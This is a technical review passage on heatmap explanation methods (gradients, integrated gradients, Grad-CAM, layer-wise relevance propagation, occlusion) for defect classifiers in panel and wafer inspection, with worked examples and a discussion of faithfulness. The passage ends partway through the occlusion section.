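# Heatmap explanations of defect classifiers in display and semiconductor manufacturing, and whether they are faithful

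## How defect classifiers are used in panel and wafer inspection

Display and chip makers photograph or electrically test their products at many points during manufacture, and they increasingly use neural networks called defect classifiers to sort the results by type of defect. A defect classifier takes one inspection image, or one map of the failed chips on a wafer, and assigns it to a class such as "scratch" or "particle". It outputs a label and a probability but no reasons, so many researchers add a heatmap, an image that gives each region or pixel a number for its supposed importance to that decision. Heatmaps are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method produces them after the classifier has been trained. A heatmap can look convincing because it highlights what an engineer expects to see, even if the classifier relied on something else.

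### Optical images of panels

Most flat screens are either liquid-crystal displays (TFT-LCD) or organic light-emitting diode displays (OLED). Both have a dense grid of thin-film transistors, the switches that drive the pixels. In automated optical inspection, cameras photograph the panels after key process steps.

*AI-Empowered Display Industry* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at BOE, a large Chinese panel maker, that classifies defects in images from all four stages of LCD production. When defects exceed a set limit, the system raises an alarm and automatically puts the glass on hold or sends it for rework, repair or scrap. According to the paper, the system has replaced 85% of the image judging that people used to do.

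*AI-Based Rapid Defect Detection Method for Display Screen Appearance* (Yin, Liu and Jiang, 2025) lists dimples, creases, scratches, burns and foreign objects within the film as defects in the visible area of a finished screen. The network must distinguish these from "false defects" such as dust, fibres and grease. A faster screening program first discards the image regions that are clearly clean, over 99% of them, so the network processes only a small part of the material. Mura, or patches of uneven brightness, is a harder case. The review *Vision-based LCD/OLED defect detection methods* (2024) characterises it by low contrast, blurred edges and irregular shape, so there is no definite border to compare a heatmap with.

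*Diffusion-Based AI Solutions for Stabilizing Automated OLED Cell Repair Processes* (Lim, Kim and Shin, 2025) describes a network that Samsung Display trained to distinguish two causes of dead pixels that look nearly identical in images. If a particle is trapped between the panel's layers, the panel fails, but if the particle is lying on top, the panel is fine. Image-processing rules could not separate the two, so an inspector made the final call before the network was trained. On a new product, with a single real image of the trapped-particle defect to learn from, the network found only 26.4% of such defects. Adding 61 synthetic images raised that to 86.8%.

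Classifiers are also used to check repairs. *Improving Automated Inspection and Repair Performance in Display Manufacturing* (2025), by Kim, Ko and colleagues, covers a defect called a dark spot, a black mark on the circuitry behind an OLED screen. One network detects whether a panel has the defect. After the repair, which leaves the panel useless if botched, another network checks whether the repair mark sits properly inside its box.

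Labels also help engineers find the machine at fault. *Deep Learning Enables Intelligent Defect Detection and Interception in LCD Manufacturing* (Xiao, Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes software at BOE that groups defects by position and compares the clusters with past cases, since a cluster near a panel's edge may point to a particular process stage. The paper reports that scrap rates among panels with suspected defects fell from 40–100% to 20–60%.

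Large display makers are still developing defect classifiers. Display Week's *2026 Symposium Program* (2026) lists a session on AI for quality control and defect detection, with talks from Samsung Display on large vision models and from BOE on step-by-step visual reasoning about defects.

### Electron-microscope images of wafers

Chip makers build many chips, called dies, at once on a thin disc of semiconductor called a wafer. Optical tools scan wafers quickly and can flag suspicious spots, but their resolution is often too low to show what is there. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) then takes a closer picture. *Scanning Electron Microscopy-based Automatic Defect Inspection for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Dehaerne, Dey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 103 papers, distinguishes detection, which establishes whether an image contains a defect, from classification, which establishes its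 type. Engineers usually need to know the type before they can change the process.

*Domain Adaptation for Image Classification of Defects in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Poniatowski, Gentner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker Infineon inspects wafers. An optical tool compares neighbouring areas of a wafer and marks anomalies, a microscope photographs each one, and a classifier sorts the photographs into two classes. Particles are foreign matter on the surface, such as dust, and point defects are impurities in the layer material that can disturb its electrical conductivity. Classification comes before any corrective action or decision to declare the product defective.

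If defects exceed control limits, an engineer investigates by comparing the images with a reference, reading equipment alarms and checking the history of the lot, the batch of wafers that moved through the factory together. According to *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026), the whole process takes days to weeks of expert time. In the paper's severity scheme, an estimated yield loss above 25% is the worst grade and calls for an immediate hold on the lot.

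*Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that current automatic systems still need human feedback. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes software in production at a company called Amedac that generates "residual heatmaps" along with defect classes for yield engineers. A residual heatmap is an anomaly map, which marks where an image departs from its normal pattern but does not necessarily explain why a classifier chose a class.

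### Wafer maps and the WM-811K dataset

A wafer map is a grid showing which dies passed and which failed electrical test. Engineers look at the shape the failures make together, because single failures mean little and different process faults leave different shapes.

Most public research on wafer maps uses one dataset, WM-811K, which Wu and colleagues released in 2015. It contains 811,457 maps, of which people labeled 172,950 (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*). The labels cover nine classes, including "none". The patterns in the table come from *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026). The causes come from *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026), which adapted them from earlier work.

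| Class | Pattern of failed dies | Associated process cause |
|---|---|---|
| Center | Concentrated at the wafer's centre | Irregular radio-frequency power or liquid flow |
| Donut | Ring around the centre | Residue left after cleaning off photoresist, the light-sensitive coating |
| Edge-Loc | Local cluster on the edge | Uneven heating, or impurities from a valve |
| Edge-Ring | Full ring at the periphery | Faulty temperature control during rapid heating |
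| Loc | Local cluster away from the edge | Leaking valves, poor pumping or vibration |
| Near-full | Most of the wafer | Photoresist rupture during ion implantation |
| Random | Scattered | Abnormal vacuum, or a burst of gas or fluid |
| Scratch | Long, line-shaped trail | Damage by robots, handling or polishing |
| None | No identifiable pattern | – |

Each cell of a map holds one of three values: 0 for background outside the wafer, 1 for a die that passed, and 2 for a die that failed. Tolani (2026) cautions in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* that a map in the class "none" may well contain failed dies, just without a systematic pattern. Tolani also cautions that no expert reviewed the unlabelled maps, so a missing label is not evidence that the wafer is good.

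About 85% of the labelled maps are in the "none" class, and the other 25,500 or so are split among the eight defect classes. A classifier that assigned every map to "none" would be about 85% accurate but would find no defect patterns. For this reason, Jia and colleagues evaluate their classifiers with measures that give every class equal weight.

So much evidence rests on this one collection because its maps are small and its labels are public. The small maps let a research group train the same network several times to check that a result holds. The 2024 review of LCD and OLED inspection found no public dataset of display defects. Kim and colleagues at Samsung Display explain that this is because photographs of a panel's circuitry are trade secrets, and their own paper shows simplified artificial backgrounds instead. A wafer map shows where chips failed but not the circuit design, which probably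 made the collection easier to release.

Unlike photographs of panels, wafer maps have no lighting, texture or blur, and the pattern that defines the class is often spread over the whole image. Findings about heatmaps on wafer maps may carry over to photographs of scratches and mura, but that needs testing.

### How a convolutional network reaches a label

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A simple example, which Tolani trained on WM-811K, takes a map of 160 × 160 pixels as input. Its first layer has 16 filters, each a 3 × 3 grid of adjustable weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at every position and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. Early filters can respond to little more than edges and dots. Later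 layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger patterns, such as part of an arc.

Between groups of layers, the network shrinks its feature maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Tolani's network does this four times, reducing the grid from 160 cells on a side to 80, 40, 20 and finally 10, while the number of feature maps grows to 128. Each cell in the final grid corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 input pixels, but through the stacked filters its value can depend on an area about 76 pixels wide, nearly half the width of the image. Several heatmap methods start from this final grid, which holds more information than earlier layers about what is present but locates it less precisely.

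The final layers combine all 12,800 numbers in the grid into one class score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *z* stands for a score, the probability of class *c* is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image scores of 4 for Scratch, 2 for Edge-Loc and 0 for Loc. Softmax gives Scratch a probability of about 0.87. If the Edge-Loc score drops to 0, the probability of Scratch rises to about 0.96, even though its own score is unchanged. A pixel can therefore raise the probability of one class by lowering the score of another, so a heatmap for a class's score may differ from a heatmap for its probability.

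Training adjusts the classifier's weights over many labelled examples until its probabilities fit the labels. The classifier can therefore learn to use anything in the images that helps predict the label, even if an engineer would not call it part of the defect.

### Why engineers want explanations

Wrong labels cost money because they send engineers to the wrong part of the factory while the real fault keeps spoiling wafers. Kim and colleagues give the example of Edge-Loc and Scratch, which can look alike when failures form a long cluster near the rim. Edge-Loc calls for adjusting a heating step, while Scratch calls for inspecting robots and handling.

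High accuracy on one test does not ensure that a classifier will work on other products. The best of the Infineon classifiers scored 98.1% on microscope images with the plain background it had trained on. It scored 81.0% on products with horizontal lines in the background and 66.9% on products with square shapes, roughly what it would have scored by always choosing the more common class. The two defect types were the same in all three cases. An engineer who could see what the network relied on might have expected the drop.

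The labels are uncertain too. According to Chu and Chung, Wu and colleagues found that some wafer maps labelled Center could reasonably have been labelled Donut or Loc. Tolani found three pairs of identical maps with conflicting labels. Dehaerne and colleagues cite evidence that manual analysis of microscope images has poor repeatability. When a network's prediction differs from the label, an explanation might help show which is wrong.

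It is unclear how far factories act on this demand. None of the five 2025 papers from BOE and Samsung Display mentions a heatmap that explains a classification, though they report accuracy, yield and labour saved. The demand is more visible in research on wafer maps, but Jia and colleagues complain that papers there usually show only that a heatmap highlights "the right region".

That phrase covers several properties that need separate tests. For example, a classifier might label an image of a panel with a hairline scratch as "scratch", with a heatmap that shows a bright streak. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person who knows the defects, such as an inspector who finds the thin streak a sensible reason for the label. Localisation is how well the heatmap coincides with the defect as people have marked it, here whether the streak covers the pixels that an inspector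 outlined as the scratch. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the network's decision depends on, here whether the network relied on the pixels highlighted by the streak to answer "scratch". Usefulness is whether showing the explanation improves people's decisions, for instance whether inspectors with the heatmap choose correctly between repairing and scrapping the panel more often than inspectors with only the label.

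A heatmap can be plausible and well localised without being faithful. For example, most of the scratched panels in the training data might have passed under one camera that left a faint band along the edge of every picture, and the network might have learned to look for the band. A heatmap that highlighted the scratch would then be plausible and well localised, but unfaithful. A heatmap that highlighted the band would look wrong to the inspector, but it would be more useful because it would show the engineer that the classifier needs retraining.

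## Heatmaps computed from inside the network

An engineer can make a heatmap for a trained classifier in two ways. Occlusion, RISE and LIME alter the image and record how the output changes, so they work on any classifier. Plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation use the network's weights and intermediate values, so the engineer needs access to the network. Each of these four methods measures something different about the same decision, so their heatmaps can differ even when the software has no errors.

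All four explain a single number from the network's output, usually the class score. In the formulas, $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

### Plain gradients

In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated it with a linear function that holds close to the image in question:

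$$S_c(x) \approx \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

The number $w_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass. The heatmap shows the absolute value of each gradient. In a colour photograph, every pixel has three gradients, and the heatmap shows the largest of their absolute values.

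Suppose an image has three pixels and the class score is

$$S = 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) - 3x_3$$

If the pixel values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the score is 1. The gradients are 2, 2 and −3, and the heatmap shows their absolute values, 2, 2 and 3. The third pixel is the brightest on the heatmap because the score is most sensitive to it, although it is black in the image and contributes nothing to the score. Brightening it would lower the score, but the heatmap does not show the direction of the change.

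The map therefore shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which is how Simonyan and colleagues interpret it. They expected these pixels to coincide with the object, but the formula does not guarantee this. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) object that a gradient does not indicate how strongly a feature is present in the image. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's value. In the example this gives 1.2, 0.8 and 0, so the black pixel disappears from the map.

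Multiplying does not help when the gradient itself is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises with its input until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

The output is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so the input made a difference, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero because the function is flat there. Similarly, a scratch could be so pronounced that making it slightly fainter would not affect the classifier's score, and the map would then be dark where the scratch is. The problem is worse when the map explains the probability rather than the score, because softmax multiplies the effect of a class's own score by $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.87 but only 0.001 at 0.999.

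Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Montavon and colleagues trained a small network to detect the handwritten digits 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. Maps of the squared gradients were patchy and gave considerable weight to the image border, which contained no information. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues found in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that, for photographs of everyday objects, fine-grained gradient maps for different classes were nearly identical, such as those for the cat and the dog in one picture. If this also holds for defects, such maps would do little to show an engineer why a classifier chose Scratch over Edge-Loc.

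Gradients are also harder to interpret on wafer maps, where each die is either 1 (pass) or 2 (fail). A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change, such as from 1 to 1.01, but no die can have the value 1.01. The engineer wants to know how the score would change if a passing die had failed, and the gradient gives this only if the score changes at the same rate all the way from 1 to 2.

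### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The user first chooses a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an all-black picture. The method then fades the baseline into the real image along a straight line and computes the gradients at every stage. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the total change in the pixel:

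$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the flat function example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 1/2 by the input change of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose.

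This agreement holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Integrated gradients assign each pixel a value, and these values add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Each value is thus the part of that difference attributed to the pixel.

The function $f = x_1 x_2$ shows how the method divides credit. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the straight path, so

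$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

By symmetry, $x_2$ also receives 1/2, so the two shares add up to the output of 1. The plain gradients at (1, 1) are both 1 and add up to 2.

But the function $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ would also give each input 1/2, even though each input raises its output independently, whereas in $x_1 x_2$ neither input has any effect without the other. Because the heatmaps are the same, an engineer cannot tell from such a map whether a classifier needs two parts of a pattern together or would respond to either one. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

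Software approximates the integral by summing over a number of steps. With 20 steps, their formula gives each input of $x_1 x_2$ a value of 0.525, so the total is 5% too high. They find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise users to compare the total with the actual difference in output. This check catches numerical errors but not a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

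The case for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms, properties that any good method should have. One axiom requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and their outputs differ, that pixel must receive a nonzero value. Plain gradients fail this, as the flat function shows. Many curved paths from baseline to image also satisfy the axioms about gradients and completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of the mathematics, cautions that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

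Sundararajan and colleagues describe the choice between integrated gradients and a related method from economics as somewhat subjective. The economics method averages over the different orders in which the inputs could be switched on. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the economics method gives each input half.

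### Choosing a baseline for a wafer map

A wafer map has at least two natural baselines. In one, every pixel is 0, as if there were no wafer. In another, the background is 0 and every die is 1, as if all dies had passed.

The function $x_1 x_2$ illustrates the difference. If $x_1 = 2$ represents a failed die and $x_2 = 1$ a passing die, the output is 2.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Value for the failed die | Value for the passing die |
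|---|---|---|---|
| All background (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All dies pass (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows are correct, but they explain the map's score relative to different baselines. The all-background baseline is an image with no wafer in it, so the presence of a working die is part of the reason the map scores higher. The all-pass baseline is a faultless wafer, so only failed dies can account for the higher score.

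Engineers will usually care more about the comparison with a faultless wafer, but with that all-pass baseline, a passing die's value in the heatmap is always zero, because the die has the same value in the image and the baseline. A classifier might distinguish Donut from Center mainly by the working dies in the middle of the ring, and this heatmap could not show that. A heatmap with the all-background baseline could, but a classifier trained only on wafers may give an empty image an arbitrary score.

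Both paths also include images that cannot occur. Jia and colleagues resize wafer maps by copying the nearest value, so that every pixel remains background, pass or fail. Integrated gradients, however, runs the classifier on maps full of values such as 1.5, which correspond to none of these categories.

In photographs of panels, an all-black baseline can similarly leave dark defects out of the heatmap. The pixels of a dark spot on an OLED panel may have values close to 0, so they barely differ from the baseline and get heatmap values close to 0, even if the classifier depends on them. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) shows the same problem in a photograph of a Doberman, where the heatmap computed with a black baseline leaves out the dog's black fur and marks the white background as important.

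Zhuo and Ge note that there is no agreement on the best baseline, and propose deriving it from the network and the image. Their method picks a reference image from another class, such as a normal wafer map for a map with failures in the centre. It then changes the original image in small steps that bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. The final image is the baseline, and the steps form the path. The resulting heatmap is meant to show which changes would make the network treat the failing map like a normal one. This suits defect inspection better than a comparison with a black image, though the result depends on the reference image.

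### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), worked only for networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages directly into the class scores. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks without retraining them.

The method first gives every feature map a weight. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $Z$ be the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average gradient of the class score over all cells:

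$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Finally, software enlarges this small grid to the size of the image by interpolating between the cells, and lays it over the image in colour.

Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5:

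$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.5\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The heatmap highlights the top left corner. In the bottom right corner the network detected a feature that counts against the class, but ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so that corner looks the same as the two cells where the network detected nothing. Grad-CAM therefore shows only where the final layer holds features that favour the class.

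Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well. These reasons concern plausibility and localisation, but the network uses the negative values to compute its score. An engineer can recover them by reversing the sign of the gradients, as the same paper proposes. In the example, this produces a map with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere.

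If the weighted sum is zero or negative in every cell, ReLU leaves the map empty. This could easily happen for the class "none" on wafer maps. Suppose the score for "none" starts from a constant of 3 and every feature map detects some kind of failure pattern, so all the weights are negative. A wafer with a few stray failures might then score 2.5 for "none", the highest of any class, but its map would be empty. The prediction would be correct and the network would have used the image, so an empty map doesn't mean the classifier ignored its input.

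The colours can also mislead an engineer comparing two images, because equally red spots may reflect evidence of different strength. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of animals in aerial photographs, describes a common way to display such maps, which rescales each one so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The strongest cell in each map then appears in the hottest colour, whether its original value was 10 or 0.01.

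Averaging the gradients also loses information. The weight of 0.5 in the example could be the average of these four gradients:

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

The gradient in the top left cell is −1, so a stronger feature there would lower the score. Grad-CAM still multiplies that cell's activation of 4 by the average gradient of 0.5 and shows the result as evidence for the class. This cannot happen in the final layer of a network that averages its feature maps before computing the scores, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient. It can happen in a network like Tolani's wafer-map classifier, which weights every cell of its final grid separately.

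### What the final grid can resolve

The more familiar limit of Grad-CAM is its resolution. For a typical input of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, according to *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). In a 7 × 7 grid, each cell corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid by interpolation produces a smooth picture but adds no information and can introduce artefacts.

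The problem is worse for wafer maps because they are smaller. Swin-Tiny, one of the networks that Jia and colleagues tested, shrinks each side of its input 32-fold, which reduces a map of 64 × 64 pixels to a grid of 2 × 2. Swin-Tiny is a transformer, but a convolutional network that shrinks its input as much would also end with four cells. A heatmap of four numbers can show which quarter of a wafer matters most, but it cannot distinguish a cluster in the centre from a ring around the edge, since both patterns cover all four quarters about equally.

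Earlier layers have finer grids, for example 56 × 56 cells for a 224-pixel input, but their heatmaps are often noisy and depend less on the class. Most attempts to sharpen Grad-CAM combine the detail of early layers with the class information of late ones.

### Sharper maps for small defects

Selvaraju and colleagues also offered a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heatmap by a fine-grained map from a modified form of backpropagation. Two later methods, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, both from 2021, weight each cell using its own gradient instead of an average. In the example above, multiplying the top left cell by its gradient gives 4 × −1 = −4, so the cell would no longer appear as evidence for the class. *On Thin Ice* uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM because the animals in its photographs are often small and faint, as many defects are.

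RefineCAM, the method in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, uses the coarse map from a deep layer to clean up the detailed but noisy map from a shallow one. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports that ordinary maps highlight too much background around small objects. To fix this, it fuses several gradient-based maps and averages the result over small patches of similar pixels, so that the heatmap's edges follow edges in the image. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Augmented Grad-CAM makes coarse maps for many transformed copies of the same image and combines them into a finer one.

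In *Region-Aware CAM*, Dong, Zou and colleagues (2025) proposed RA-CAM for surface defects. It removes small gradients on the assumption that they are mostly background noise. They tested it on two sets of photographs of industrial parts, KSDD and KSDD2. KSDD shows commutators, the rotating contacts in electric motors, and only 52 of its images show defects. The table compares the highlighted area with the defect area that people marked. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that is defective, and recall is the share of the defect that is highlighted.

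| Method | KSDD: overlap | KSDD: precision | KSDD: recall | KSDD2: overlap | KSDD2: precision | KSDD2: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 17.5% | 19.3% | 65.6% | 38.7% | 49.2% | 64.4% |
| LayerCAM | 16.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 42.0% | 60.5% | 57.9% |
| RA-CAM | 25.2% | 30.7% | 58.3% | 45.5% | 71.2% | 55.8% |

On KSDD, about four fifths of the area that Grad-CAM highlighted was not defective. RA-CAM had the best overlap on both collections because it highlighted less background, but it also missed more of the defect. LayerCAM did better than Grad-CAM on one collection and slightly worse on the other, so a finer map does not always overlap the defect better.

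These figures measure localisation. RA-CAM has a setting for how many gradients to remove, and Dong and colleagues suggest choosing it by how well the heatmaps overlap the defects marked in the training images. A method tuned this way will tend to draw heatmaps that fit the defect, even when the classifier relied on something next to it. This may not matter to a factory that wants to outline defects cheaply, but it matters to one that wants to audit the classifier. *Network Knowledge Prior Guided Learning for Data-Efficient Surface Defect Detection* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, LTGrad-CAM, which adds detail from shallow layers and also cuts off gradients to suppress the background.

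Finer-CAM, another method in the review of class activation mapping, explains the difference between two class scores, $S_c - S_d$, where $d$ is a close alternative to $c$. An ordinary map shows everything that supports a class, including features shared with similar classes. Suppose the weight of a "long cluster" feature is 0.8 for Scratch and 0.7 for Edge-Loc, and the weight of a "thin line" feature is 0.5 for Scratch and 0.1 for Edge-Loc. In an ordinary map for Scratch, the long cluster has the greater weight. Finer-CAM subtracts the Edge-Loc weights, which leaves 0.1 for the long cluster and 0.4 for the thin line, so the thin line has the greater weight. According to the review, this improved localisation on photographs of birds and cars. It seems well suited to pairs of defects that people confuse, where the engineer already accepts that there is a pattern and wants to know why it received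 one label and not the other.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the class score backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the distributed quantity relevance. Relevance equals the class score at the output, and each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

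An input with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ contributes $a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$. Suppose a neuron's two inputs have activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1 and 2. The contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2, so the output is 4. If the neuron's relevance is also 4, each input receives 2. A plain gradient would give the inputs 1 and 2, because it depends only on the weights. LRP shows how the score divides among the pixels when each neuron's relevance is distributed to its inputs by a given rule.

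The total stays the same from one layer to the next, which Bach and colleagues describe as a conservation law:

$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R_p$$

Simple proportional division has a weakness. If the neuron has a third input that contributes −3.9, the sum of the contributions is only 0.1. With a relevance of 1 to distribute, the three inputs would receive 20, 20 and −39. The epsilon rule prevents such explosions by adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

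$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j \pm \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to neuron $j$ plus its bias, a constant that the network learns, and $\varepsilon$ takes the same sign as $z_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares shrink to 10, 10 and −19.5, which add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. In the two-input example, $\varepsilon = 1$ would give each input 1.6, for a total of 3.2 instead of 4. Biases also absorb relevance. Relevance is therefore conserved exactly only if $\varepsilon$ is zero and the network has no biases, or if the software redistributes what $\varepsilon$ and the biases absorb.

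The z-plus rule avoids small denominators in another way, by counting only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^+}\,R_j$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the third input contributes −1, so that the output is 3. Simple proportional division gives the inputs 2, 2 and −1. The z-plus rule gives them 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Both sets of numbers add up to 3, but the second has no trace of the input that worked against the result. The rule is a special case of the alpha-beta rule, with which Bach and colleagues let the user set how much positive and negative contributions count.

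Montavon and colleagues gave the z-plus rule a theoretical basis. They treated each neuron's relevance as a small function of its inputs and approximated it around a nearby point where it is zero. This gives the rule if the inputs cannot be negative. They also showed that a method can be conservative without explaining anything, for example by spreading the score evenly over all pixels or assigning it all to the first pixel. Whether an LRP map is informative depends on the rule for dividing relevance, which users have to choose.

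People who use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often choose several rules for one network. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), Montavon, Binder and colleagues discuss how to select a rule for each layer. In medicine, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. An LRP heatmap for a defect classifier is therefore hard to interpret unless the rules are reported with it. There is evidence that with some rules the heatmap hardly depends on the network's later layers.

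Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection by showing that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. For example, one network might add two inputs directly. For the input (1, 1), its output is 2, and the z-plus rule assigns 1 to each input. Another network might first compute $h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and then subtract $h_2$ from $h_1$, which always gives the same output. But the rule passes all the relevance to $h_1$ because $h_2$ has a negative weight, so the inputs receive 2/3 and 4/3.

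How much this matters depends on what the engineer wants to know. No change to an image could distinguish the two networks, so their maps should be the same if they are meant to show which pixels the output depends on. An engineer who wants to trace the steps of the computation might accept different maps, because the steps differ. But the z-plus rule would be a poor record of those steps, since it leaves out the subtraction.

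### One thin scratch in four heatmaps

Imagine a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of a panel with a bright horizontal scratch 60 pixels long and 2 pixels wide. Suppose that the classifier labels it "scratch" and relies on the scratch to do so. The descriptions in the table follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment.

| Method | Question | What the heatmap could show |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Which pixels would change the score fastest? | Speckles on the scratch and just beyond its ends, where more bright pixels would lengthen it, or very little if the score has levelled off |
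| Integrated gradients with a black baseline | How much does each pixel account for in the change from a black image? | A thin line on the scratch, with some credit for bright circuitry nearby |
| Grad-CAM with a 7 × 7 grid | Where does the final layer hold features that favour the class? | A soft blob two or three cells long and at least 32 pixels thick, 16 times the width of the scratch |
| LRP with the z-plus rule | How does the score divide if only positive contributions count? | A thin line, perhaps with faint outlines of the background pattern |

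An inspector would probably prefer one of the thin lines to the blob, although the classifier and its decision are the same in every row. If the scratch were dark instead of bright, the line from integrated gradients could vanish, because the scratch would nearly match the black baseline. If a metal track ran alongside the scratch, a few pixels away, the Grad-CAM blob would cover both, so the inspector could not tell from the blob which one the classifier had used.

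## Explanations from altered images and stand-in models

An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier used a scratch or the metal track beside it can cover each in turn and see how the output changes. This works even when the supplier of the inspection software keeps the network secret. Occlusion, RISE and LIME do this systematically. They usually track the probability of a class rather than its score.

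### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a plain fill, such as black or grey, and runs the classifier again at every position. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the class for the intact image and $x_{-p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the patch's value in the heatmap is

$$O_p = f(x) - f(x_{-p})$$

Suppose the classifier gives "scratch" a probability of 0.90. Covering the scratch with the patch lowers it to 0.20, and covering the track lowers it to 0.88, so the heatmap values are 0.70 and 0.02. If the fill itself has no effect, the classifier relied on the scratch.

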